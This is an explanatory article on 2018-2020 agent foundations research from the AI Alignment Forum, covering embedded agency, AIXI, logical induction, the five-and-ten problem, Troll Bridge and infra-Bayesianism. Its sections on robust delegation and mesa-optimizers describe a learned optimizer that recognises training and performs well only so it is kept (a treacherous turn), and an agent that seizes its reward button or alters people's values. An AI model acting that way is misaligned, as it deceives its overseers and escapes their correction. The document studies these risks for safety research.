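# Agent foundations research on the Alignment Forum, 2018 to 2020

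## The Alignment Forum and the idea of an embedded agent

Agent foundations is research into the mathematical principles of reasoning, decision-making and goal pursuit. Its researchers intend it as groundwork for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers had in mind. Typical questions are what a rational agent should believe about a mathematical statement it has not had time to prove, and when it can trust a more capable version of itself. The answers are definitions and theorems, rarely software. Between 2018 and 2020, most of this work came from researchers at or associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They posted most of what they chose to publish on a website called the AI Alignment Forum.

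### From one forum to another

The Alignment Forum replaced a narrower site, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which MIRI opened in March 2015 for technical discussion of its own research agenda. By 2018, the old site had become awkward to maintain and hard for newcomers to enter. The field had also grown, and agent foundations was now one of several paradigms. The people running the old forum wanted its theorists to talk with researchers who approached alignment differently, for instance through experiments on machine learning systems. Together with the team behind LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, they built a replacement on LessWrong's code. It opened in beta on 10 July 2018 and launched on 29 October 2018. The new site also took over the old one's content, as its lead developer, Oliver Habryka, explained in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*.

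The builders wanted a place where specialists could talk among themselves and outsiders could still read the discussion. Only members could post or comment on the Forum, and the 50 to 100 members came from MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, academic groups and their collaborators. Every post and comment also appeared automatically on LessWrong, where anyone could reply, and members could promote good replies to the Forum. The two sites shared accounts but kept separate reputation scores.

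Before the launch, the team asked the people it had invited to the beta what they wanted to read, and 34 answered. On a scale where 4 meant a post every week or two and 5 meant a third of all posts, new theory of the kind MIRI produced averaged 4.4 and new machine-learning work averaged 4.2. A gap that small means little among 34 hand-picked people, but the scores suggest that interest in theory was not confined to a minority on the new site, even though the site was no longer devoted to it.

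On launch day the Forum began publishing *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), a series of hand-drawn posts by two MIRI researchers. A version appeared on the preprint server arXiv in early 2019, and the pair substantially revised all versions in August 2020. The series gave MIRI's scattered research problems a common subject, an agent that is part of the world it is trying to understand and change.

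### AIXI, an agent outside its world

To see why that should be a problem at all, it helps to start with a theory that ignores it. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed in the 2000s, is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that knows nothing in advance about its environment and learns to collect as much reward as possible. At each time step $k$ it chooses the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \ldots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \ldots + r_m] \sum_{q:\, U(q,\, a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

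The formula is easiest to read from the right.

- The last sum runs over programs $q$, each of which is a candidate environment. A universal Turing machine $U$ (an idealised computer that can run any program) takes $q$ and the agent's actions $a$ and returns observations $o$ and rewards $r$.
- The condition under that sum keeps only the programs that would have produced exactly the history in question. Each new observation therefore strikes out the programs that predicted something else.
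- A surviving program of $\ell(q)$ bits gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$. A 10-bit program outweighs a 13-bit one by eight to one, a formal version of Occam's razor.
- The square bracket adds up the reward from now until the final step $m$.
- The alternating maxima and sums in front are a lookahead. At every future step the agent takes its best action, then weighs up everything the environment might send back.

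The arg max at the far left returns the first action of the best plan. The environment responds, and the calculation starts again at step $k+1$.

Nobody can run AIXI, because it is uncomputable, but Demski and Garrabrant still regard it as a real success because it makes them feel that they understand how a certain kind of agent works. Their complaint is that this kind of agent is *dualistic*, meaning that it stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. The environments AIXI considers are all computable and AIXI itself is not, so the agent is made of more powerful stuff than the world it acts on.

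Much of what theorists can prove about such agents also depends on *realizability*, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Some guarantees hold without it. Suppose the agent's prior gives hypothesis $h$ the probability $\pi(h)$. The agent's overall prediction then assigns any evidence $e$ a probability of at least $\pi(h) \cdot h(e)$, where $h(e)$ is the probability that $h$ gave it. Taking logarithms shows that the agent's total prediction loss can exceed that of $h$ by at most $-\log \pi(h)$, however much data it sees. If $h$ has a prior probability of 1 in 1,024, for example, the agent's total loss is at most ten bits greater than that of $h$, even if every hypothesis is false.

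Good predictions in this sense are a weak guarantee, though. Without realizability, the agent's beliefs can swing forever between wrong hypotheses, its probabilities can be miscalibrated, and it can get the causal structure of the world wrong. The known results on how well AIXI acts, rather than how well it predicts, all assume realizability.

### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the contrast with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold every game he might be playing in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. AIXI describes Alexei well. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, as people and all physical computers do. She doesn't need a robot body for this, since even a program on a server is part of the physical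 world. Her situation differs from Alexei's in four ways, each of which makes part of the formula above fail.

Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels. In AIXI's formula, the actions $a_1 \ldots a_m$ are inputs that enter the environment from outside, so it makes sense to ask what the environment would return for a different input. Emmy's action is itself a fact about her environment. She will only ever take one action, and she isn't given a function from possible actions to results. If the world also contains a copy of her, or an accurate prediction of her, her choice appears in several places.

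Emmy is smaller than her environment. AIXI sums over every computable world, but Emmy cannot store an exact model of even one world that contains her, so realizability fails. A commenter under *Embedded Agency (full-text version)* objected that a part can mirror the whole in perfect detail, as in many fractals. The reply was that this requires infinite sets, in which a part can have as many elements as the whole, and real computers have finite memory.

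Emmy can also inspect her own reasoning and rewrite it to improve herself, so she has to consider whether the rewritten Emmy will still have the same goals. AIXI's rule for choosing actions never changes, and AIXI never appears among its own hypotheses because it is uncomputable and all the programs $q$ are computable.

Finally, Emmy is made of the same sort of parts as the rest of the world, while Alexei can treat himself as indivisible. Emmy's parts can fail or work against her.

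These differences overlap. Emmy can improve herself only because she has parts to rearrange, and the copies that make her input and output channels ill-defined can exist because the world is much larger than she is. The 2018 account was an informal survey and did not prove that AIXI fails in all these ways. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, later set out to prove the commonly asserted failures formally, working mainly with a variant of AIXI that treats both its actions and its observations as draws from one universal distribution.

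Each difference suggests a research problem. *Decision theory*, in this setting, is the problem of how an agent can compare its options when it may be able to prove in advance which one it will take. In the standard example, the five-and-ten problem, a formal agent reasons its way into picking a $5 bill over a $10 bill. *Embedded world-models* is the problem of forming useful beliefs about a world too big to model. It includes logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. Infra-Bayesianism later approached the world-models problem by dropping the assumption of realizability. The other two problems, *robust delegation* and *subsystem alignment*, are closest to everyday worries about AI.

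### Trusting a smarter successor

Robust delegation concerns an agent that builds a more intelligent successor to carry on its goals. In one sense the first agent holds all the power, because it decides what the successor will be, but in another sense the successor does, because it is far more intelligent. People building an advanced AI system are in the first agent's position, and an AI system that upgrades itself is too. A less dramatic example is a person who makes a plan and relies on their later self to follow it. Demski and Garrabrant treat these as the same problem because, to an embedded agent, its future self is another part of the environment.

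The problem is hard because the first agent cannot check the successor's decisions one by one. If it could work them out in advance, it would not need the successor. It has to trust that the successor will apply its intelligence to the right goals without knowing what the successor will do. Researchers call this Vingean reflection, and formal attempts at it tend to fail in one of two ways. An agent that trusts its successor because it trusts the output of its own style of reasoning runs into Löb's theorem, which implies that no consistent formal system of the usual kind can prove that whatever it proves is true. An agent that trusts its successor without any such reason can stay consistent, but it may put a task off forever because each day it is confident that tomorrow's self will do it. Existing results applied only to limited designs, such as agents that aim for "good enough".

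The first agent must also specify what it wants, which raises the problem of Goodhart's law. A measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimizes the measure. "Embedded Agency" distinguishes four ways this happens.

- *Regressional*: the measure is an imperfect guide, so picking the highest scorers disappoints. A basketball team chosen by height alone will play worse than the height of its players suggests.
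- *Causal*: the measure and the goal go together without the first causing the second. Carrying an umbrella does not make it rain.
- *Extremal*: strong optimization pushes into extreme cases where the old correlation no longer holds.
- *Adversarial*: some other agent manipulates the measure.

These problems appear roughly one after another as optimization gets stronger, so success against a weak optimizer is poor evidence about a strong one. Jessica Taylor's *quantilization* is a partial remedy for the extremal case. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of actions trusted to have an average error of at most $c$, discards all but the top-scoring fraction $f$, and picks one of the remaining actions at random. In the worst case all the error is in that top fraction, so the expected overestimate is at most $c/f$, or $100c$ when $f$ is 1 percent. The bound holds, but someone still has to supply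 the trusted distribution. Lowering $f$ also seems to improve performance until the point of failure, and a quantilizer has no particular reason to build successors that quantilize.

If the successor has to learn its goal from a reward button that its builders press whenever it does well, seizing the button is a better strategy than pleasing them. A design by Daniel Dewey avoids this by having the agent score the predicted outcomes of each plan with its *present* measure of value, so a plan to tamper with that measure scores badly. Demski and Garrabrant were struck by how completely this removes the problem, unlike many other patches, which the agent would work to get around. But an agent that learns its goals from people might still find it easier to change the people, for example with a drug that makes them want nothing but the drug. Designers still need a way to point an agent at human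 values without giving it a reason to tamper with those values.

### Optimizers inside optimizers

Subsystem alignment concerns the same problem within a single agent. To solve a hard problem, an agent has to split it into parts, and the subsystems that handle those parts may develop goals of their own. A house-building system, for example, might create a component whose goal is to build stairs. This is harmless if the component pursues that goal only as part of building the house, but less so if stairs are its only goal. Careful design might be enough when designers write every component themselves. The problem is harder when they have a program search a huge space of possibilities for a solution that scores well. Machine learning works this way, and for a rich enough problem, the solution it finds might itself be an optimizer.

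Demski and Garrabrant call the outer search the *base optimizer* and an optimizer that it finds a *mesa-optimizer* ("mesa" being the opposite of "meta"). They argue that the two will have different objectives. The mesa-optimizer's objective must have helped with the base objective on the cases the search checked, or the search would have rejected it. But the mesa-optimizer also has to simplify the problem, since there is no point in running the same search twice, so its objective will tend to be a useful stand-in for the base objective. For example, a base optimizer with the objective of making pizza may find a mesa-optimizer with the objective of kneading dough. The stand-in scores well during training, but the outside world never quite matches the training cases. The two objectives can conflict there, and a capable mesa-optimizer may exploit the difference. In the worst case, it recognises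 that it is in training and performs well only so that the search keeps it, a version of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a treacherous turn.

The August 2020 revision added a toy calculation showing that testing alone cannot provide a general guarantee of safety. Suppose we want a program that only ever prints 1, a single 0 would be a catastrophe, and we cannot read the code. Some programs of length $L$ print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. To be certain that a random program never does this, we would have to watch it for as long as the slowest of these takes to fail. That time is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function of $L$. Averaging over programs doesn't help, because dividing by their exponentially large number still leaves a function that outgrows every computable one. Real training is nothing like drawing programs at random,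 so we can't use the result to estimate the danger in practice.

Demski and Garrabrant cite evolution as evidence that search can produce misaligned optimizers. Evolution selected for reproduction but produced intelligent animals that want many other things. This shows that misaligned optimizers can arise from an enormous amount of search, but not how readily ordinary training would produce them.

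The standard statement of the problem is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues. It overlaps closely with this part of *Embedded Agency*. Garrabrant is one of the paper's five authors, and the series had already cited a draft of it under the title "The Inner Alignment Problem". The series at first used the terms "optimization daemons" and "inner optimizers", but later switched to "mesa-optimizers" to match the paper, a change listed in *Updates and additions to "Embedded Agency"* (2020).

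### One problem, and a doubt about it

Demski and Garrabrant insist that the four problems are facets of a single one. Links between the problems are easy to find in their own material. Goodhart's law in its causal form is a failure to foresee the effects of one's actions, which is a problem of decision theory, and in its adversarial form it reappears as the mesa-optimizer. Most of the problems were already on MIRI's earlier list of things worth understanding about alignment, but Demski and Garrabrant presented them as one puzzle about what an agent is. Under the opening post, *Embedded Agents* (2018), a reader asked what share of the alignment problem this puzzle represents and what the other large pieces are. Garrabrant would not give a number. He compared agent foundations to science and most other alignment research to engineering, and said he was trying to find out what the other pieces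 were.

In a comment on another post in the series, *Embedded World-Models* (2018), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist more sharply challenged the hope of finding for Emmy what AIXI provides for Alexei. The comment later became a post of its own, *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?*. Theories of ideal rationality, nostalgebraist argued, usually begin with a set $S$ of strategies that an agent could carry out. They then define a rule $R$: search all of $S$ in light of the evidence, and do what the best strategies recommend. $R$ performs superbly but is almost never in $S$ itself. AIXI's method of prediction, for example, searches over computable strategies but is uncomputable. Any agent that someone can build is a single member of $S$, and every practical lesson about good reasoning is already contained in some member, so $R$ adds only the benefit of doing things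 no real agent can do. Calling a good agent an approximation to $R$ doesn't help either. A strong chess player will often agree with the rule "consult every possible player and weight their moves by past results" without following it, even roughly.

One reader also answered with chess. Searching the full tree of moves is optimal but takes far too much computation, yet searching a few moves deep and then estimating who is ahead makes a decent chess program, so the ideal did guide the practice. nostalgebraist replied that one optimum can be approached along many routes, just as many infinite series add up to π. Some of those series are accurate after a few terms and others are useless, and you can't tell which from the value of π. Similarly, a method's becoming ideal with unlimited computing power does not explain why its cut-down version works.

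That reply seems right but limited, and Demski and Garrabrant grant part of the point when they say that embedded agents must solve problems "different in kind" from approximating an ideal Bayesian. There was also some evidence that a theory can apply to the agents it describes. *Reflective oracles*, a 2015 construction by Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano, answer questions about machines that themselves consult the oracle. They avoid contradiction by answering at random when a definite answer would refute itself. Agents equipped with a reflective oracle can reason about each other as ordinary parts of the world, but they still need unlimited processing power, so the construction does not resolve nostalgebraist's doubt about real machines.

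## Logical induction and reasoning about one's own choices

An agent with a reflective oracle and unlimited processing power knows everything that follows from its beliefs, but real agents don't. A person can know exactly how to compute the 87,653rd digit of π without knowing whether it is a 7. This is logical uncertainty, and an agent can reduce it only by thinking more, not by observing the outside world.

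*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, shows that ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of doubt. Let $\phi$ be the claim that the digit is a 7, and suppose it is true. Then $\phi$ follows logically from $1+1=2$, as every mathematical truth does. By the laws of probability, a claim is at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of $\phi$ as of $1+1=2$.

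Demski and Garrabrant explain what goes wrong with the obvious repair, which is to start with a rough prior over mathematical claims and update it on each theorem once it is proved. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no computable probability distribution fits all the consequences of a rich enough theory. The agent's prior therefore contains no correct hypothesis, and its beliefs swing wildly as it proves more theorems.

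### Beliefs as market prices

Garrabrant and his co-authors treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices. A share in a sentence $\phi$ is worth \$1 if $\phi$ is true and nothing otherwise. A probability of 50 percent on day $n$ means anyone can buy or sell the share for 50 cents that day. A theorem prover slowly produces a growing set of proved sentences, $D_1 \subseteq D_2 \subseteq \ldots$. A *trader* is a program that reads each day's prices and places orders.

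Write $T_i$ for the trades made on day $i$, and $\mathbb{W}$ for any assignment of true and false to sentences that $D_n$ has not yet ruled out. The trader *exploits* the market if the possible values of its holdings,

$$\Big\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ consistent with } D_n \Big\},$$

have a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, it risks a bounded amount and can make unbounded gains. The *logical induction criterion* requires that no trader running in polynomial time exploits the market, and a market that meets it is a logical inductor.

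The criterion produces good reasoning because a trader can profit from any pattern not reflected in the prices. Suppose nobody can efficiently predict late digits of π, and the market keeps pricing "the $n$th digit is a 7" at 8 cents. A trader who buys these shares collects 10 cents on average for each, and can bound its risk by never holding more than one share's worth of unsettled claims. Its profits would grow without bound, which the criterion forbids, so the price has to approach 10 cents. Similarly, if $\phi$ and its negation together cost well under a dollar, a trader can profit by buying both without understanding what $\phi$ means.

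Beliefs about the market itself could still cause a paradox. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could buy below 50 cents and sell at or above it, no price would be stable. The definition therefore requires each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices, which guarantees that a stable set of prices exists.

The central theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for any such theorem prover. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list twelve properties that philosophers and mathematicians had wanted from reasoning under logical uncertainty. They designed logical inductors to have only two, computability and resistance to efficient bettors. The other ten followed, including calibration, consistency in the limit, and the expectation that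 one's future beliefs will be better than one's present beliefs. Getting these ten without designing for them is strong evidence that the criterion captures something real about reasoning.

But logical inductors have what the same researchers call "abysmal runtime", and there is no computable bound on how long one must wait for good beliefs. Nobody can direct a logical inductor to concentrate on one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture, either. The researchers hoped that a version with a few simple traders might work in a limited domain, but they had not tested this. The doubt nostalgebraist raised about cut-down versions of ideal reasoners therefore applies here too, even though this ideal reasoner is computable.

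A later result suggested that the break with Bayesian methods was less complete than it had seemed. Someone who chooses which theorems to show a naive Bayesian can push its belief in an undecided claim up and down at will. Sam Eisenstat, a MIRI researcher, found a prior that resists this "trolling". MIRI described it as a Bayesian solution to one of the basic problems that had led to non-Bayesian tools. It solved only that problem, and Demski's comic-strip account, *An untrollable mathematician illustrated* (2018), still called logical induction the gold standard.

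The 2016 paper also left open how an agent should reason about actions it does not take. Before Fermat's last theorem was proved, a mathematician could sensibly discuss what would follow if it were false. The proof showed that its falsehood implies a contradiction, from which anything follows. In the limit, a logical inductor assigns probability zero to the theorem being false, so nothing guarantees that its beliefs conditional on that case are reasonable. An agent choosing between actions regularly has to consider such cases. If its program is deterministic, the program outputs only one action, and considering any other involves a *logical counterfactual*, a claim about what would happen if an algorithm gave an output that it provably does not give.

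### Why a logical agent takes the \$5

The five-and-ten problem shows how an agent that reasons about its own choices can choose badly. An agent has to pick a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill, and cares only about money. The universe is a program $U$ that returns whatever amount the agent's program $A$ picks. Each program has access to the other's source code. Before choosing, $A$ searches at length for a proof that $A()=5 \rightarrow U()=x$ (taking the \$5 yields $x$) and $A()=10 \rightarrow U()=y$ (taking the \$10 yields $y$), where $x$ and $y$ can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with $x > y$, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10. Demski and Garrabrant show that with enough search time the agent always takes the \$5, even though the \$10 is worth more.

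The reason is Löb's theorem. If a system can prove that a proof of some statement $P$ would make $P$ true, then it can prove $P$ outright. With $\Box$ meaning "it is provable that",

$$\Box(\Box P \rightarrow P) \rightarrow \Box P.$$

In the following argument, let $P$ be the sentence "if the agent takes the \$5, it gets \$5, and if it takes the \$10, it gets \$0".

1. Suppose $P$ is provable. The agent eventually finds the proof and, since 5 is more than 0, takes the \$5.
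2. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
3. The agent does not take the \$10. In formal logic an "if" statement with a false condition is automatically true, so the second half of $P$ is true as well.
4. A proof of $P$ would therefore make $P$ true, and the agent can prove this by examining the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, $P$ is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the \$5.

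Every step is logically valid. The mistake is using a logical "if", which is true whenever its condition is false, to predict what would happen. Researchers call the result a spurious proof. An agent that looks for short proofs first, and acts on what it finds, does take the \$10 in this simple universe. But in an equivalent universe that is harder to predict, the shortest proof can be spurious.

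Probabilities don't avoid the problem. If an agent is certain that it won't take action $A$, then $P(A)=0$, and its estimate of how likely an outcome $B$ is given that action becomes

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(B \,\&\, A)}{P(A)} = \frac{0}{0}.$$

A little uncertainty makes the fraction meaningful, but its value can still be unreasonable. Suppose an agent would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It will expect a right turn to go badly because it expects to be malfunctioning whenever it turns right, and it will always go left for that reason alone.

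One remedy is the *chicken rule*, under which an agent that proves it will not take an action immediately takes it. As long as its logic is consistent, the agent can then never prove what it will do. A related remedy, epsilon-exploration, makes the agent try each action at random with a small probability to learn the real results. These results can also mislead it. For example, a security guard who steals once at random may get away with it because nobody could have predicted the theft, but employers who judge character well will avoid a guard who steals as a policy.

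Demski and Garrabrant treat the case of an agent taking \$5 instead of \$10 as a sign that we don't understand what people do when they consider an option they know they will reject. A person might think "I'd have to be blind to take the \$5" and still see that taking it would be worse. Demski and Garrabrant were not predicting that future AI systems would make this mistake.

### The troll under the bridge

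The chicken rule blocks the spurious proof, but Eisenstat found a problem in which the rule itself does the damage. Demski presented it in *Troll Bridge* (2019). An agent can cross a bridge or take a worse route through a stream. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", which in the basic version means that the agent's own logic is inconsistent. That logic is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. The payoffs are

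$$U = \begin{cases} -10 & \text{if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent,} \\ +10 & \text{if the agent crosses and PA is consistent,} \\ \phantom{+1}0 & \text{if the agent does not cross.} \end{cases}$$

The agent looks for a proof of what each action yields and takes the action with the highest proven payoff. Suppose it could prove that crossing yields −10 and crossed anyway. Its program lets it cross only if it has also proved that crossing yields something better. PA would then prove contradictory payoffs for an action the agent actually takes, so PA would be inconsistent, the troll would blow up the bridge, and the payoff would be −10. The agent can reason this way about itself, so it can prove that if crossing provably yields −10, then it does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that crossing yields −10, and it takes the stream.

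Staying off the bridge is reasonable for this agent, which acts only on proofs and cannot prove that its own logic is consistent. But its certainty that the bridge would have exploded if it had crossed is strange, because it reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

An agent that weighs probabilities makes the wrong decision. This agent assigns probability zero to anything its logic refutes. Under its form of the chicken rule, it crosses if it gives crossing a probability of zero. Otherwise it picks the action with the higher expected payoff. The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crossed because of the chicken rule. Suppose again that the agent has proved that crossing yields −10. It would never choose −10 over 0, so only the chicken rule could make it cross, and the bridge would then explode. The agent can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also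 prove that crossing yields −10, and it becomes certain that crossing would bring the worst outcome.

The agent refuses to cross no matter how small the loss from an explosion. If the loss were only 0.000001, an agent weighing that risk against a gain of 10 should cross unless it was more than 99.99999 percent sure of an explosion. Demski also reported, without including a proof of the claim, that an exploring agent built on logical induction might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 on each trip, and then find the Löbian proof and stop crossing.

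Troll Bridge bears on an old dispute between two decision theories. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) judges each action by what the agent should expect on learning that it had taken it. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) judges each action by what it would cause. In the Smoking Lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, while smoking itself is harmless. EDT appears to advise against smoking because smokers are more likely to have the lesion, although abstaining does nothing to remove it. Demski came to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion", with inconsistency in place of the lesion and crossing as its symptom.

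One reader thought the agent's reasoning sounded sane, because it should not cross if crossing would mean it had proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski replied that a chess player has to work out what a move leads to before deciding that only a madman would make it. Otherwise the player might avoid a good move only because it looks insane, when it looks insane only because the player avoids it. He did not claim such situations were common or high on his list of worries about AI. Troll Bridge is a test for theories of counterfactuals, and its value depends on whether a good theory ought to pass it.

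### Counterfactuals that ignore the proof

Eisenstat concluded that agents need counterfactuals that are separate from both proofs and conditional probabilities. In this discussion, "CDT" covers any theory of that kind, whether or not its counterfactuals are about physical causes. Such an agent can prove that crossing implies −10 and still expect that *if it were to cross*, it would get +10. The Löbian argument then fails, because it relies on the step from "the agent proves that crossing is bad" to "the agent doesn't cross". Demski writes in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) that he resisted this for a long time because he couldn't see what would make such counterfactuals correct. Eisenstat thought that nothing had to make them correct, just as probability theory constrains beliefs without dictating a prior.

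In *Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019), and in a revised argument of October 2020, Demski argued that a bookmaker can take money from any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. Suppose an agent expects \$10 on learning that it has taken some action, but expects the action to cause a gain of only \$6. A bookmaker can sell it a contract for \$9 that pays whatever the action yields, with a refund if the agent does something else. When the time comes to act, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for \$7. The agent now uses its causal estimate of \$6, so it accepts and loses \$2. Oesterheld and Conitzer published a parallel argument, *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021), in a philosophy journal.

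The expected loss shrinks as the action becomes less likely, so the agent loses almost nothing in expectation from a mismatch about actions it almost never takes. Demski was at first unsure how much weight to give arguments of this kind. The argument also assumes that the bets don't affect the original decision, which a defender of CDT could question. Eisenstat nevertheless came to accept the argument.

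This left Demski with a Dutch book argument for EDT and the Troll Bridge argument against it. He proposed computing counterfactuals separately but having them agree with conditional expectations in real situations. If an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations for crossing are both +10, the bookmaker has no mismatch to exploit. Within the Löbian argument, a supposed proof that crossing is bad would lower the conditional expectation but not the counterfactual one, so the agent would still cross, and for a good reason. The argument then fails, and the conditional expectation can stay at +10 too.

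By 2021 Demski considered the problem "mostly settled", but he had not built a theory that produces this agreement instead of assuming it. Even that theory would leave problems such as counterfactual mugging, in which an agent does best by honouring a commitment it would have made before learning a fact.

### Avoiding impossible worlds

Jessica Taylor, who co-wrote "Logical Induction", wanted to get rid of logical counterfactuals. In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020), she argued that no good account of them exists and that reasoning about an incoherent world eventually reaches a contradiction. Her example is a robot that learns its source code is "A", takes action X, and later wonders what would have happened if it had taken Y. Since A provably outputs X, a world in which A outputs Y is impossible.

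*Counterfactual nonrealism* is the view that there is no fact about what would have happened. While an agent is still deciding, it doesn't know what it will do, so it can ask what follows from each action. These questions are useful only while it doesn't know its choice. For an observer with more computing power who already knows what the agent will do, every statement about what follows from the other action is trivially true, so one agent can't easily judge another's decision. An agent that becomes sure of its action too early also faces the five-and-ten problem again.

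Taylor came to prefer *policy-dependent source code*. On this view, if the robot had taken Y, it would have been a different program and would have seen that its code was "B". This describes a possible world, and it removes the spurious proof because an agent imagining a different choice no longer assumes that its code is A. But it also makes what the robot sees now depend on its whole policy, including choices it has yet to make, and giving up the usual order of cause and effect makes the analysis much harder.

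In the comments, Demski raised a more damaging problem. Suppose an agent has learned over many rounds that going left gives a reward of 10 and going right gives 5. To evaluate going right, it must imagine a world that produced a program which goes right despite this experience. Such a world might differ from ours in other ways, and the reward for going right might be 100 there. The agent could then go right for a reward that exists only in the imagined world. Taylor answered that it is even stranger to imagine a perfect optimizer choosing the worse option, and that her proposal, though unfinished, had at least not been proved impossible. Demski found it more plausible than before but still expected it to fail in this way.

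Taylor had earlier tried to fix EDT directly. In *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* (2018), she observed that an agent certain to take the \$5 is in a very unstable position. If it gives any positive probability to taking the \$10, the 0/0 disappears and its estimates become exactly right. She therefore defined an oracle that answers questions about conditional probabilities, including those of machines that consult it. Its answers must be a limit of cases in which every possibility has positive probability. She proved that such oracles exist and that an EDT agent using one always takes the \$10.

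The result does not hold for choices made in stages. Suppose one agent can either take a payoff of 0 or pass control to a second agent, which can choose a payoff of 1/2 or 1. In one equilibrium the second agent chooses 1/2, because in the nearby cases that define the limit, the first agent is more likely to take 0 if the second chooses 1. Taylor called this a serious problem, because a threat that is never carried out can still determine the decision. The oracle also cannot be built, which is true of reflective oracles as well.

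### Learning and self-trust

Alex Appel, a MIRI contractor and summer intern who writes as Diffractor, studied the same problems in agents that learn. Appel's "Cooperative Oracles" (2018) looked for reflective oracles that lead the agents sharing them to mutually beneficial outcomes. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) concerns asymptotic decision theory, in which an agent keeps several hypotheses about how its choice fits into the world and discards those that don't match what it sees. In the game of chicken, an earlier version sometimes treated an identical opponent's move as fixed, drove straight and crashed. Appel added a test that discards a hypothesis in regular use if "what happens when this action is put in" differs from "what happens given that I take it". With this test, the agent's average shortfall against the best response tends to zero.

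The proof requires a fixed, finite list of hypotheses that includes the true environment. An embedded agent can't count on this last condition, called realizability. Appel's largest obstacle in extending the proof to a growing list was guaranteeing that the true environment would pass the tests.

Eisenstat's 2018 *tiling* result concerns Vingean reflection, the problem of trusting a more capable successor. An agent tiles if it approves of successors that make decisions the way it does. Eisenstat showed that agents with logical uncertainty can tile under certain conditions, which Demski later spelled out. The agent must not face problems in which its choice is linked to someone's prediction of it, and it needs feedback on the actions it did not take. An agent on its own never gets such feedback, though a human overseer might supply some.

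Demski's "Radical Probabilism" (August 2020) drew the broader lesson from logical induction that Bayesian updating is only one rational way to change one's mind. A logical inductor's prices can change through further thinking, without any new observation to condition on, and efficient traders still can't exploit them. On this view, a change of mind is rational when nobody can exploit it. In "My Current Take on Counterfactuals", Demski compared this approach with infra-Bayesianism, which gives up realizability instead. He thought that a full theory of rationality would need both changes, but did not know of a formalism that could combine them.

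## Infra-Bayesianism and Cartesian frames

Most of the theorems behind Bayesian learning depend on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. With realizability, the merging-of-opinions theorem guarantees that the agent's predictions converge to what actually happens. That guarantee doesn't hold without realizability, though some others do if the environment eventually settles into stable statistics. Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, called the assumption of stable statistics unrealistic on the podcast AXRP in March 2021, saying that everything interesting in the world happens before it reaches equilibrium.

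Kosoy explains the failure of realizability in terms of computation. An agent must use all its hypotheses, so each of them must be easier to compute than the agent itself, and no such hypothesis can describe a world that contains the agent. A Bayesian agent is therefore certain of something false, that the world is simple enough to be one of its hypotheses. No prior avoids this problem, because for any prior there is a sequence in which each bit is 1 exactly when the prior, given the earlier bits, assigns a 1 a probability below one half. An agent with that prior never learns to predict the sequence.

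### Hypotheses about part of the world

Kosoy's answer was to let a hypothesis describe part of the world and leave the rest open. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) defined an incomplete model as a convex set of probability distributions over sequences of observations, where "convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members. For example, the hypothesis that every even-numbered bit is 0 corresponds to the set of all distributions that give this pattern probability 1. The odd-numbered bits can be anything, even uncomputable. For a single yes-or-no event, the set is an interval of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.45.

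The agent assigns no probabilities to the members of the set, a state known as *Knightian uncertainty*. A prior over them would defeat the purpose, because averaging them would produce a single distribution with definite predictions about the odd bits.

Kosoy's 2017 forecaster is a betting market that generalizes logical induction. Given a countable list of incomplete models, its forecasts converge, under some technical conditions, to every model on the list that fits the data. Standard methods don't automatically do this. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026), which uses incomplete models in the interval form, cites a result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane on Solomonoff induction, AIXI's method of prediction. The usual guarantee for Solomonoff induction is too weak to ensure that it learns a computable pattern that holds only on selected bits.

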